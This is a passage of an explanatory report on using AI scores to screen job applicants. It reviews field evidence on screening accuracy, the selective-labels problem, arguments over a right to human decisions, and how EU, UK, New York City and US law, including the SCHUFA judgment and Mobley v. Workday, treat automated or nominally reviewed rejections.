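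Candidates selected by the model but not by the screeners were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates selected by both. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many had no referral, had no previous job, or had a degree from a less prestigious college.

This comparison covers applicants the model selected but a human would have rejected, so it is strong evidence for letting software advance applicants and weaker evidence for letting it reject them. But Cowgill also reports that limiting human discretion reduced both wasted interviews and missed candidates. Adding the screeners' judgment to the model's barely improved predictions, and Cowgill found no group of candidates that the screeners judged better than the model did.

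The software in all three studies was trained on results, such as who passed an interview or who did well at work. Many newer tools instead use a language model to rate a CV against a job description. Unless someone has checked those ratings against later results, these studies give little reason to think the ratings would beat a recruiter's judgment.

### AI interviews with human decisions

In the fourth study, an AI interviewer gathered information (role 1) but human recruiters made every decision, so the study is not evidence for automatic rejection. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test before deciding. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer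 service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, according to a study abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). In addition, 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Since the last two figures are almost equal, the share of recruits who stayed through the first month barely changed. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results.

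The gain came with recruiters still involved in the decision. They took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper accordingly treats the voice agents as a technology for collecting information.

Rejecting people early can rule out applicants whom recruiters would choose if they had better information. In the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters shortlisted applicants using CVs and a CV score, while others also had a report on an AI interview. Recruiters with the report chose people who had weaker CV scores but showed stronger skills in the interview. A cut-off on the CV score could have removed some of these people before the interview. The interview also had a drawback, since only about a quarter of invited applicants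 completed it.

The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* coded 40 representative works on recruitment software and found none establishing that software can safely make the final decision. Cowgill's experiment comes closest for the earlier step of choosing whom to interview, but it covered only one company and one kind of job.

### Consistent scores and inconsistent recruiters

Supporters of automatic rejection can also argue that human screening is arbitrary. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, an applicant's chance of an interview depended partly on which recruiter got the CV. Li and colleagues also cite research in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV, and an ethnography of elite firms where recruiters favoured people who shared their hobbies. At the Danish job portal, whose recruiters do not see candidates' gender, Kaya and Bogers found that women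 were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories.

A fixed formula gives the same data the same score every time. An employer can also test the formula in ways that would not work with a recruiter, for example by submitting the same CV a thousand times under different names.

Consistent scoring does not help applicants if the software is consistently biased against them. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading language models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were identical. A biased tool affects every vacancy it screens, which may be more than a single recruiter handles. Some tools are also inconsistent, as identical CVs received different scores on Talenteria.

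The best reply is that a biased tool may still be an improvement. Cowgill points out that a model marking down inexperienced candidates can still help them if recruiters would have marked them down more. For applicants, the comparison that matters is with the employer's previous practice, and the results have been mixed. Cowgill's model brought in more non-traditional candidates. The usual model in *Hiring as Exploration* would have brought in fewer Black and Hispanic candidates, and the Danish software on its own would have selected women at a lower rate than the recruiters did.

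An employer may get the benefit of AI scores without letting them reject applicants automatically. In an experiment by Mallory Avery and co-authors (2024), the scores only informed evaluators, and those who saw them stopped rating women lower than men. But evaluators would presumably follow unfair scores too, since participants in a study by Wilson and colleagues closely copied biased advice.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to any defence of AI decisions that rests on human failings. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of human and AI flaws leaves out. Their objection is stronger for a final interview than for the first look at a CV, when a recruiter with 31 seconds has little time for such considerations.

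### Mistakes that nobody sees

Employers lack evidence about how the applicants they rejected would have performed, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose an employer hires the 100 highest scorers among 1,000 applicants and 80 of those hired do well. The employer's records would look the same whether 10% or 80% of the other 900 would have done well. The score is excellent if the figure is 10%, but no better than random selection if it is 80%.

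Software trained on such records can make the problem worse, as Cowgill's mathematical model shows. In the model, the training data record who got an offer and treat applicants whom nobody interviewed like applicants who failed. Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between one applicant of type A and one of type B. If interviewed, 50% of type A would pass and 30% of type B, but the recruiters prefer type B. If q is the share of cases in which they nevertheless pick type A, the software learns these success rates:

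type A: q × 50%

type B: (1 − q) × 30%

If the recruiters are inconsistent enough to pick type A 40% of the time, the rates are 20% and 18%, and the software correctly learns to prefer type A. If they pick type A only 20% of the time, the rates are 10% and 24%, and the software reproduces their prejudice. The software learns to prefer type A only if recruiters pick type A more than 37.5% of the time. Their inconsistency is useful because it produces evidence about people they would normally reject. Cowgill notes that software that decides consistently may remove this source of evidence. Once the software has learned to reject type A, nobody will interview type A by accident.

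Recruiters' mistaken rejections are just as invisible. A recruiter who throws away a good CV never learns of the mistake and, unlike software, leaves no score that an employer could examine later. But different recruiters make different mistakes, so some applicants whom one would overlook get through with another.

An employer can get the missing evidence if it is willing to pay for it. Someone can read a random sample of low scorers' applications to see how they look on paper, but interviewing or hiring some of them shows more. The exploring model does this systematically. In the simulation, it produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the usual model, but 17 more than the recruiters. Li and colleagues knew of no vendor that sold such a model.

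*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, tracked applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. Success at other employers is an imperfect measure, because they may share the first employer's prejudices and someone who thrives in one job might have failed in another. But it is still better evidence than an employer gets from its own hires alone.

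### The claim to individual consideration

An applicant may object to a score even if it is accurate on average. Suppose software lowers the score of anyone with a five-year gap in employment, because people with such gaps have tended to leave early. One applicant spent those years running a relative's shop without pay and learned what the job requires. The software can be wrong about her even if the pattern holds in general, and she may feel that a person should at least have looked at her application.

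The idea behind this complaint is that people deserve to be assessed as individuals, case by case, which *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) calls individualised justice. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it, because it requires judging a case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. A model trained on earlier applicants cannot do this, because it scores new applicants by generalising from those earlier ones.

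Binns also sees two difficulties with individual judgment. It can make decisions inconsistent, since two managers who each consider the gap on its merits may reach different conclusions. An employer may also apply it unevenly, as when a manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones, where applicants most need individual consideration.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds no general justification for a right to have a human decide. Huq writes mostly about decisions by the state, but private employers usually owe people less justification than governments do, so the claim to a human decision is probably no stronger against them.

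Huq argues in part that the contrast between humans and machines is exaggerated. Software can take account of individual facts if someone supplies them, for example by adding a question about unpaid work to the application form. Humans also generalise, as when a recruiter who distrusts employment gaps applies a rule that is often based on fewer cases than the software uses.

Huq then separates predictions from findings about the past, with the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, based on that statistic. A friend who walks past and sees the screen has a different kind of evidence, which would have changed if the screen had been another colour. Huq thinks statistical evidence can be good enough for a prediction. The difference matters more when a decision blames someone for something they did, particularly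 if the decision is meant to deter others.

Most hiring scores are predictions, so on this reasoning an applicant with a low score has no special claim to have a person read their application. Software that rejects someone for supposedly cheating in an online test makes an accusation about the past, which supports a demand for evidence about that person and not just about people who type like them. Huq doubts that even this leads to a general right to a human decision, since software can use individual evidence and humans often rely on statistics.

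Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions match the outcomes, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of success do succeed. An employer that automatically rejects low scorers would have trouble honouring this right, because it cannot check the calibration of low scores unless it deliberately interviews or hires some of the people who receive them.

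Others have made similar arguments. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes Huq's argument to mean that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers several purposes of the European right, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. Adam-Prassl wants to find other legal ways of giving people agency, rather than leave them subject to machines' decisions.

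The most awkward fact for the applicants' case is that individual consideration was scarce before scoring software arrived, since spending half a minute on a CV hardly counts as individual consideration. A right to a thorough reading would give applicants far more than most of them had before, and the reading would take 833 hours in the example of 10,000 applications.

A more modest claim is that a person should review a rejection when the applicant points to something the software got wrong. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one official checked. If 2% of 9,500 rejected applicants asked for a review, 190 reviews of five minutes each would take about 16 hours. That is a manageable amount of work, but it helps only applicants who suspect a mistake and know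 they can ask for a review.

### Responsibility without control

Another objection is that scores let an employer make a reviewer responsible for decisions the reviewer hardly controls. A manager who has ten seconds for each of 9,500 low scorers will need about 26 hours to confirm their rejections and will learn almost nothing about any of them, yet the manager's name will be on every rejection. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes European data protection law for giving no guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review.

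This counts most heavily against role 4, the recommendation to reject, though it is usually presented as an argument against relying on scores in general. When Cowgill's screeners learned the model's assessment, they deferred to it. A reviewer who always defers has the same effect on applicants as automatic rejection, but makes it harder to tell who decided. Automatic rejection involves no such reviewer, so the obvious person to question is whoever chose the software and set the cut-off.

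In Huq's account, people make the judgments behind an automated decision earlier, when they choose the training data and decide what the software should predict. An employer could therefore name a manager who answers for those choices and for testing the results. But that manager would never see individual applications. Someone who sets a cut-off in January may not learn until a complaint arrives in June that it has been excluding people with foreign qualifications. A reviewer with enough time could have noticed in the first week.

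A ban on automatic rejection therefore works only if employers respond by giving reviewers that time. If they instead just have reviewers click a button to confirm each rejection, applicants are no better off, and it is no longer clear who is responsible for the decision.

### Recommending people only for advancement

A possible compromise is to let software recommend people only for advancement (role 3). If the number of places is fixed, though, each recommendation lowers the other applicants' chances:

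chance without a recommendation = places left ÷ applicants left

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer has 100 interview places. It interviews everyone the software recommends and fills the remaining places from the other applicants.

| Applicants recommended | Places left | Average chance for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

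For the 900 others in the last row, the result is the same as with a cut-off just below the hundredth-highest score.

The compromise helps when a recommendation adds an interview place instead of taking one from someone else. Recruiters could choose 100 interviewees as usual, and the software could then propose 20 more from the applicants they passed over, so nobody would lose an interview. The number of jobs is still limited, so some of the original 100 may lose an offer to one of the 20, but only after an interviewer has met both. Cowgill's results suggest that the extra interviews could be worthwhile, because the candidates whom only the model selected did particularly well. Nobody loses an interview under the compromise, either, if the employer interviews everyone who meets a fixed standard, however many that is.

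An employer with a fixed number of places can reserve some for applicants the software does not recommend. If the software fills 60 of the 100 places and recruiters fill 40 by reading the remaining applications, the applicants in that remaining group have an average chance of 4.3%. That is less than half their chance without the software, but it does not fall to zero when the software recommends more people. The recruiters' own searches at the Danish job portal had a similar effect.

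Reserving places also helps the employer check the software. Interviewers can notice when it recommends an unsuitable applicant, and interviewing the 40 others can reveal suitable applicants it missed. If 18 of the 60 applicants it recommended get offers and only 4 of the 40 others do, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If 8 of the 40 get offers, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the employer would need several hiring rounds to tell whether the software chose better than the recruiters.

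### The five roles compared

The table applies the five roles to the example of 10,000 applications for 100 places. As before, a proper reading takes five minutes, and recruiters read 500 applications if they do not read them all. The lower figure for role 1 assumes that they spend one minute on a summary of each application. The lower figure for role 4 assumes that they spend ten seconds confirming the rejection of each of the other 9,500 applications.

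| Role of the score | Reviewer hours | Errors the employer can see | Consistency | Who answers for a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information only | 167 to 833 | Poor interviewees; faults in summaries only if someone checks the originals | Depends on the reviewer | The reviewer |
| 2. Score or ranking | 42 to 833 | Weak high scorers; strong low scorers only if someone reads them | Same scale for all, but reviewers stop at different points | The reviewer for applications read; unclear for the rest |
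| 3. Recommendation to advance only | 42 to 833 | Weak recommended applicants; strong others if they have reserved places | High for those recommended, lower for the rest | Unclear if no places are left for the others |
| 4. Recommendation to reject | 68 to 833 | Wrong labels, if reviewers have time to find them | High if reviewers confirm everything | Formally the reviewer |
| 5. Automatic rejection | 42, plus 16 if 2% ask for a second look | Few without appeals or deliberate testing | High if the same data always get the same score | The employer |

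The upper figure for the first four roles is the time needed to read every application. In roles 2 to 5, almost all of the saving comes from leaving applications unread. If an employer reports a 90% saving and also says that a human considers every applicant, one of those claims is probably wrong.

Roles 2, 3 and 4 can therefore become close to role 5 when applications pile up, without anyone deciding on the change. An employer that openly chooses role 5 at least knows it needs another way to find mistakes, and it has time for one. Reading a random 5% of the rejected applications and answering the 190 requests would take about 55 hours. Adding the 42 hours for the top 500 brings the total to 97 hours, which is 29 more than an employer in role 4 spends if its managers confirm each rejection in ten seconds.

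## When the law treats an advisory score as a decision

The law may distinguish between an employer whose software rejects applicants automatically and one whose managers confirm each rejection in ten seconds, even though the two treat applicants almost identically. Some rules cover only decisions in which no human took a real part, while others cover any software meant to evaluate applicants. US discrimination law is mostly about the effect on applicants, whether a person or software made the decision.

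### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The right applies if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to let employers avoid the rule simply by having a human click the button that rejects an applicant.

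The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it much harder to argue that a score is only advisory because someone else makes the final decision. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions. Hiring vendors often make the same argument about the employers who use their scores.

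The court said Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, so the difficult question was whether calculating a score could count as a decision. The court held that it could if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low.

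The court also worried about evasion. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

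### From credit to hiring

The judgment mentions hiring only in passing, when it quotes an introductory passage of the GDPR that gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of automated decisions. But the arrangement in the case is familiar in hiring, where a vendor supplies the score, as SCHUFA did, and an employer uses it, as the bank did.

An applicant who wanted to rely on the judgment would need evidence of how the employer used the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. Such evidence is scarce in hiring, and even the pymetrics records lack it.

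A high rejection rate among low scorers also proves less in hiring than in lending, because most applicants for a popular job are rejected anyway. In the example of 10,000 applications, the reviewer reads the top 500 and invites 300, so 97% of all applicants are rejected. An applicant with a low score would probably have been rejected without the software too.

The difference in rejection rates between high and low scorers is more informative. The reviewer rejects 40% of the top 500 and 100% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because the low scorers are weaker candidates. An employer could test this by hiding the scores on a random set of applications. If reviewers advanced 10% of low scorers when they could not see the scores and none when they could, the score would be determining the outcome for that 10%.

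Reading a random 5% of the low scorers' applications would not change the legal position much. Even if the reviewer found 24 suitable people and advanced them all, the employer would still reject more than 99% of the low scorers, almost all without anyone reading their applications.

Unlike SCHUFA, which calculated scores for its own business and supplied them to lenders, many hiring vendors process applicants' data on an employer's instructions. The employer is then responsible under the GDPR for both the score and the rejection, and cannot say that another company was responsible for the score. This makes the gap in protection that worried the court smaller. It is less certain that the judgment applies to an employer that builds and runs its own tool, because the court's argument about evasion concerned cases with three parties.

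Such an employer could still break Article 22 if its managers were not really involved in the decisions. The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, someone who routinely applies automated profiles without any influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

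The same guidelines are more permissive about the exceptions, and say that automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically sift them any other way. It is unclear how far this exception extends. Reading 10,000 applications takes 833 hours, which five people could do in about a month, so automation might be much cheaper without being necessary. Consent is a weak alternative because it must be freely given, and applicants can hardly refuse if refusing rules them out for the job.

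In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would largely settle the question about the 833 hours in employers' favour. The changes to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026 left Article 22 as it was, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree on the rewrite separately.

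### Recruitment tools under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies software mainly by its intended purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, which is legal but subject to special duties. The high-risk category covers software intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates.

A tool that evaluates candidates can be high-risk even if a human has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. It is enough that the tool appreciably influences the decision, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others.

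In one of the guidelines' examples, a tool sorts applicants into "high fit" and "low fit" and produces a top five. Recruiters can override it, but it is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. In another, software checks applicants' backgrounds and gives each a risk score, and those marked "high risk" may be excluded before anyone reads their files. The Commission treats the human review in that example as largely formal. On this reading, every role in which software produces a score or recommendation (roles 2 to 5) is high-risk. The guidelines are a draft, so the wording may change, and courts would not have to follow even the final version.

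The Act has exceptions for software that does a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register, or organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database. A vendor might try to describe a score as preparatory too, because a recruiter decides later.

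That argument fails for almost any suitability score, because none of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including by predicting their performance at work. Estimating how well an applicant would suit a job clearly fits that definition.

The boundary is less clear for software that only provides information (role 1). A tool that changes the file format of a CV is probably exempt. A tool like HireVue's, which reports how well applicants met the job requirements, would be harder to exempt. The draft guidelines also warn that some tools are banned rather than subject to extra duties. A system that infers emotions in the workplace is illegal regardless of its safeguards.

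High-risk status does not forbid automatic rejection or require a human to decide each case. Article 14 requires vendors to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to remain aware of automation bias. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

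These duties cover some of what a reviewer needs, but awareness of overreliance is a low standard. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the software's recommendations influenced even participants who thought they were poor. A vendor could add a warning about overreliance to the dashboard and argue that it had complied, while managers kept rejecting the red applications in seconds. The duty would be more meaningful if regulators asked for results, such as how many deliberately wrong scores managers caught in a trial.

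### The postponement to December 2027

None of these duties applies to recruitment tools yet. The July amendments moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which vendors can follow to show they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Another postponement would need a new law, because the legislators chose a fixed date instead of waiting for the standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

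How the rules treat existing software may matter more than the delay. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to Legal 500, this is assessed for each type and model, not for each copy. Vendors therefore have a reason to release their products by November 2027 and change them as little as possible afterwards. But hiring software changes often, with vendors like Talenteria releasing monthly updates, so regulators will have to decide when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change. Software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes it.

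Until then, Article 22 is the main EU rule on whether a score may reject someone. It already applies to both old and new software.

### The UK's choice for employers

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it in February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement. For involvement to be meaningful, a person with authority and competence must actually consider the case and be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Anyone applying the test must also take into account how far the decision was reached through profiling, so the more a rejection rests on a score, the harder it is for the employer to show that a human made it.

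The UK thus put into law roughly what the European authorities had said in guidelines, but it also made automated decisions easier to justify. A decision now has to fit one of the three old exceptions only if it uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Otherwise, an employer can reject applicants automatically if it has an ordinary legal basis for using their data and provides certain safeguards, including human review on request.

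Employers can therefore choose between real human involvement in every case and automated decisions with safeguards. In the example of 10,000 applications, human involvement takes up to 833 hours, while automatic rejection takes about 58 hours, including reviews on request.

Having managers click through the 9,500 low-scoring applications takes about 26 hours and gives the employer no legal benefit, because the decisions still count as automated and the employer must still provide the safeguards. On these figures, reviewing rejections on request would take longer than the clicking only if more than 3% of rejected applicants asked for a review.

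Some employers do not realise which option they have taken. In the ICO's case, the employer believed that a human was deciding, although the manager only glanced at the red applications. It is also unclear how much consideration is enough. The law sets no minimum time, and a reviewer who spends one minute on a CV may have considered it properly or only looked for something that confirmed the score.

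### New York City's "substantially assist or replace" test

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers a tool only if its output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

Under the city's rules, a score substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer considers nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgment. A heavily weighted score can therefore fall outside the law if another criterion counts for as much.

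Formal weights are also a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total in which the software's score counts for 30%, a manager's rating of the CV for 35% and a rating of the cover letter for 35%, all out of 100. The score has the lowest weight, so the law seems not to apply. But suppose the scores range from 20 to 90, while the manager, who is in a hurry, gives everyone between 65 and 75 on both ratings. The largest difference each can make to the total is:

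software's score: 0.30 × 70 = 21 points

manager's two ratings together: 2 × 0.35 × 10 = 7 points

The score can move an applicant three times as far as the manager's rating can. The less attentive the manager is, the more similar the ratings become and the more the score determines the ranking, even though the formal weights stay the same.

The evidence on compliance is consistent with this weakness, though it cannot prove that the definition is to blame. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, not used such tools, or concluded that their tools did not substantially assist a decision. Outsiders cannot tell which, because employers do not have to publish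 their reasons for thinking the law does not apply to them.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Fines deter little if nobody finds the violations. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

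### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Any such limit comes from discrimination law, and the most important test so far of how it applies to these tools is a case in California. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a platform that many large employers use to handle applications, and has gotten none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to.

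Workday argues that it makes no hiring decisions. Its customers keep full control of hiring, a spokesperson told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). US discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Lin found nothing in the law that treats software differently from a person doing the same job.

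Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor could not be liable as their agent, no one would be liable.

A vendor is not liable as an agent if its software only applies criteria the employer chose. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer sorts by age. The ICO makes a similar distinction when it says a fixed eligibility question involves no evaluation, but the consequences differ, because the employer that sorted the spreadsheet would still be liable for age discrimination.

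In 2025 the case raised the question of whether a score can count even if a human makes the decision. Mobley wanted to notify other applicants over 40 whom Workday had "denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that there were no such people because it never recommends anyone. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

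Lin rejected the argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley claimed that Workday's AI took part in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection, so an applicant with a "low" match could qualify. The group is limited to applicants whose applications went through Workday's AI with a result other than a recommendation to hire, and whose result reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. Lin left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" counts as a recommendation.

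Lin's ruling goes further in one respect than SCHUFA, where the score counted as a decision only because banks relied on it so heavily. Lin held that the applicants could proceed as a group whatever weight each employer gave the scores, because the alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms. But the ruling only determined who could receive notice of the lawsuit. It did not decide whether Workday had broken the law, and the plaintiffs must still prove that its tools disadvantaged older applicants.

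Two rulings in 2026 let most of the case proceed. In March, Lin held that job applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law over disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. HR Dive notes that Workday had cited two federal appeals courts that held the opposite, so a higher court could still disagree with Lin. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. California law makes a vendor directly responsible for its own part in hiring, as well as for what its customers do.

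The plaintiffs have since asked Lin to let them represent several nationwide classes of applicants. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their main argument is that Workday used the same screening technology across its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether the technology produces unequal results.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also argued that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer turns them on and configures them itself. If Workday succeeds, the age claimants could still sue one by one, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software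 de IA* (2026) reports, though few people can afford a lawsuit over a single job application.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs' statements report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on at least one disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long series of rejections weaker evidence that the software is biased. It does not show that the software is fair, because most applications fail anyway, and a biased tool could lower older people's chances without changing the result for most of them. If 4% of younger applicants and 2% of older ones got an interview, 98% of the older applicants would still report rejection or silence.

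Answering the question would require comparing older and younger applicants' results with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Workday says this is because the data it had to hand over contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Federal retreat and the states' response

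The federal government used to support claims of this kind. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) filed a brief in Mobley's favour, citing its own guidance on measuring the unequal effects of AI in hiring. It later deleted that guidance. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. As part of the same change in policy, the EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

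Applicants can still sue, and the judge in Mobley's case has continued to apply disparate impact. But the federal retreat from it matters a lot for hiring scores, because proving disparate impact takes data on thousands of applicants, and each applicant sees only their own rejection. A federal agency can demand that data during an investigation, while a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. Mobley sued in 2023, and in March 2027 the court will still be deciding whether applicants can sue as a group.

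Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, even if no one intended it. California and Colorado have written their own rules for automated decisions. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest state provision on employer liability.

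The Connecticut rule may change less than that description suggests, because even before AI, employers could not escape federal discrimination law by delegating hiring to someone else, as Lin explained in the 2024 order. The rule's main use may be to stop employers from arguing otherwise, which would make cases quicker and cheaper for applicants.

### How a narrow definition rewards nominal review

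The rules differ most in how an employer benefits when a manager spends ten seconds confirming the rejection of a low-scoring applicant. The table covers the case where the manager can see the application but does not read it.

| Rule | What matters | What the manager's click changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 GDPR | Whether the employer draws strongly on the score | Probably nothing, if managers almost always follow low scores |
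| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | Whether the software is meant to evaluate applicants | Nothing |
| UK, Article 22A | Whether a person really considered the case | Nothing |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | Possibly everything, if the employer can point to another criterion with at least equal weight |
| US discrimination law | Whether the procedure has an unjustified unequal effect | Nothing for the employer, but the vendor can say that the employer decided |

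In New York, an employer that admits it relies on a score must pay for an audit and publish results that may embarrass it. If it also gives a manager's rating the same weight as the score, it can argue that it has to do neither. The added rating doesn't help applicants, and they lose the audit. The law therefore mainly burdens employers that are open about their use of scores, which is presumably not what legislators wanted.

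A broad definition also has a drawback. Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk whether managers read every application carefully or never open the low scorers' files, so classification alone gives employers no reason to improve their review. The UK test gives them one, because an employer that really reviews every case does not have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. But a regulator applying that test has to look at what managers do, whereas it can classify software from the vendor's description.

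If an applicant tracking system logs when a reviewer opens and closes each application, a regulator can see from the logs that one manager rejected 9,500 people in a week without opening their files. Outsiders have to rely on cruder evidence, such as the time on a rejection email. Mobley applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour, which helped persuade Lin that software had plausibly made the decision. An employer could avoid leaving such evidence by delaying its rejection emails until office hours.

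## How explanations of a score are made and how far they can be trusted

OQ could not check her credit score because SCHUFA kept the details secret. Hiring software can supply reasons along with a score. The employer can use a formula simple enough to read, or software can estimate how much each input contributed to the score, find what change would have altered the result, pick reasons from a standard list, or have a language model write a rationale. These methods can give different reasons for the same rejection, and they differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the score.

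### One rejection and a formula anyone can read

Suppose an employer scores applicants with this formula and rejects anyone below 60:

score = 20 + 4 × years of experience + 10 if certified + 0.5 × test mark

An applicant with three years' experience, no certificate and a test mark of 46 scores 20 + 12 + 0 + 23, or 55. The formula needs no further explanation. A reviewer can redo the sum, and if the applicant does in fact hold the certificate, they can see that the employer's record is wrong and that the score should be 65.

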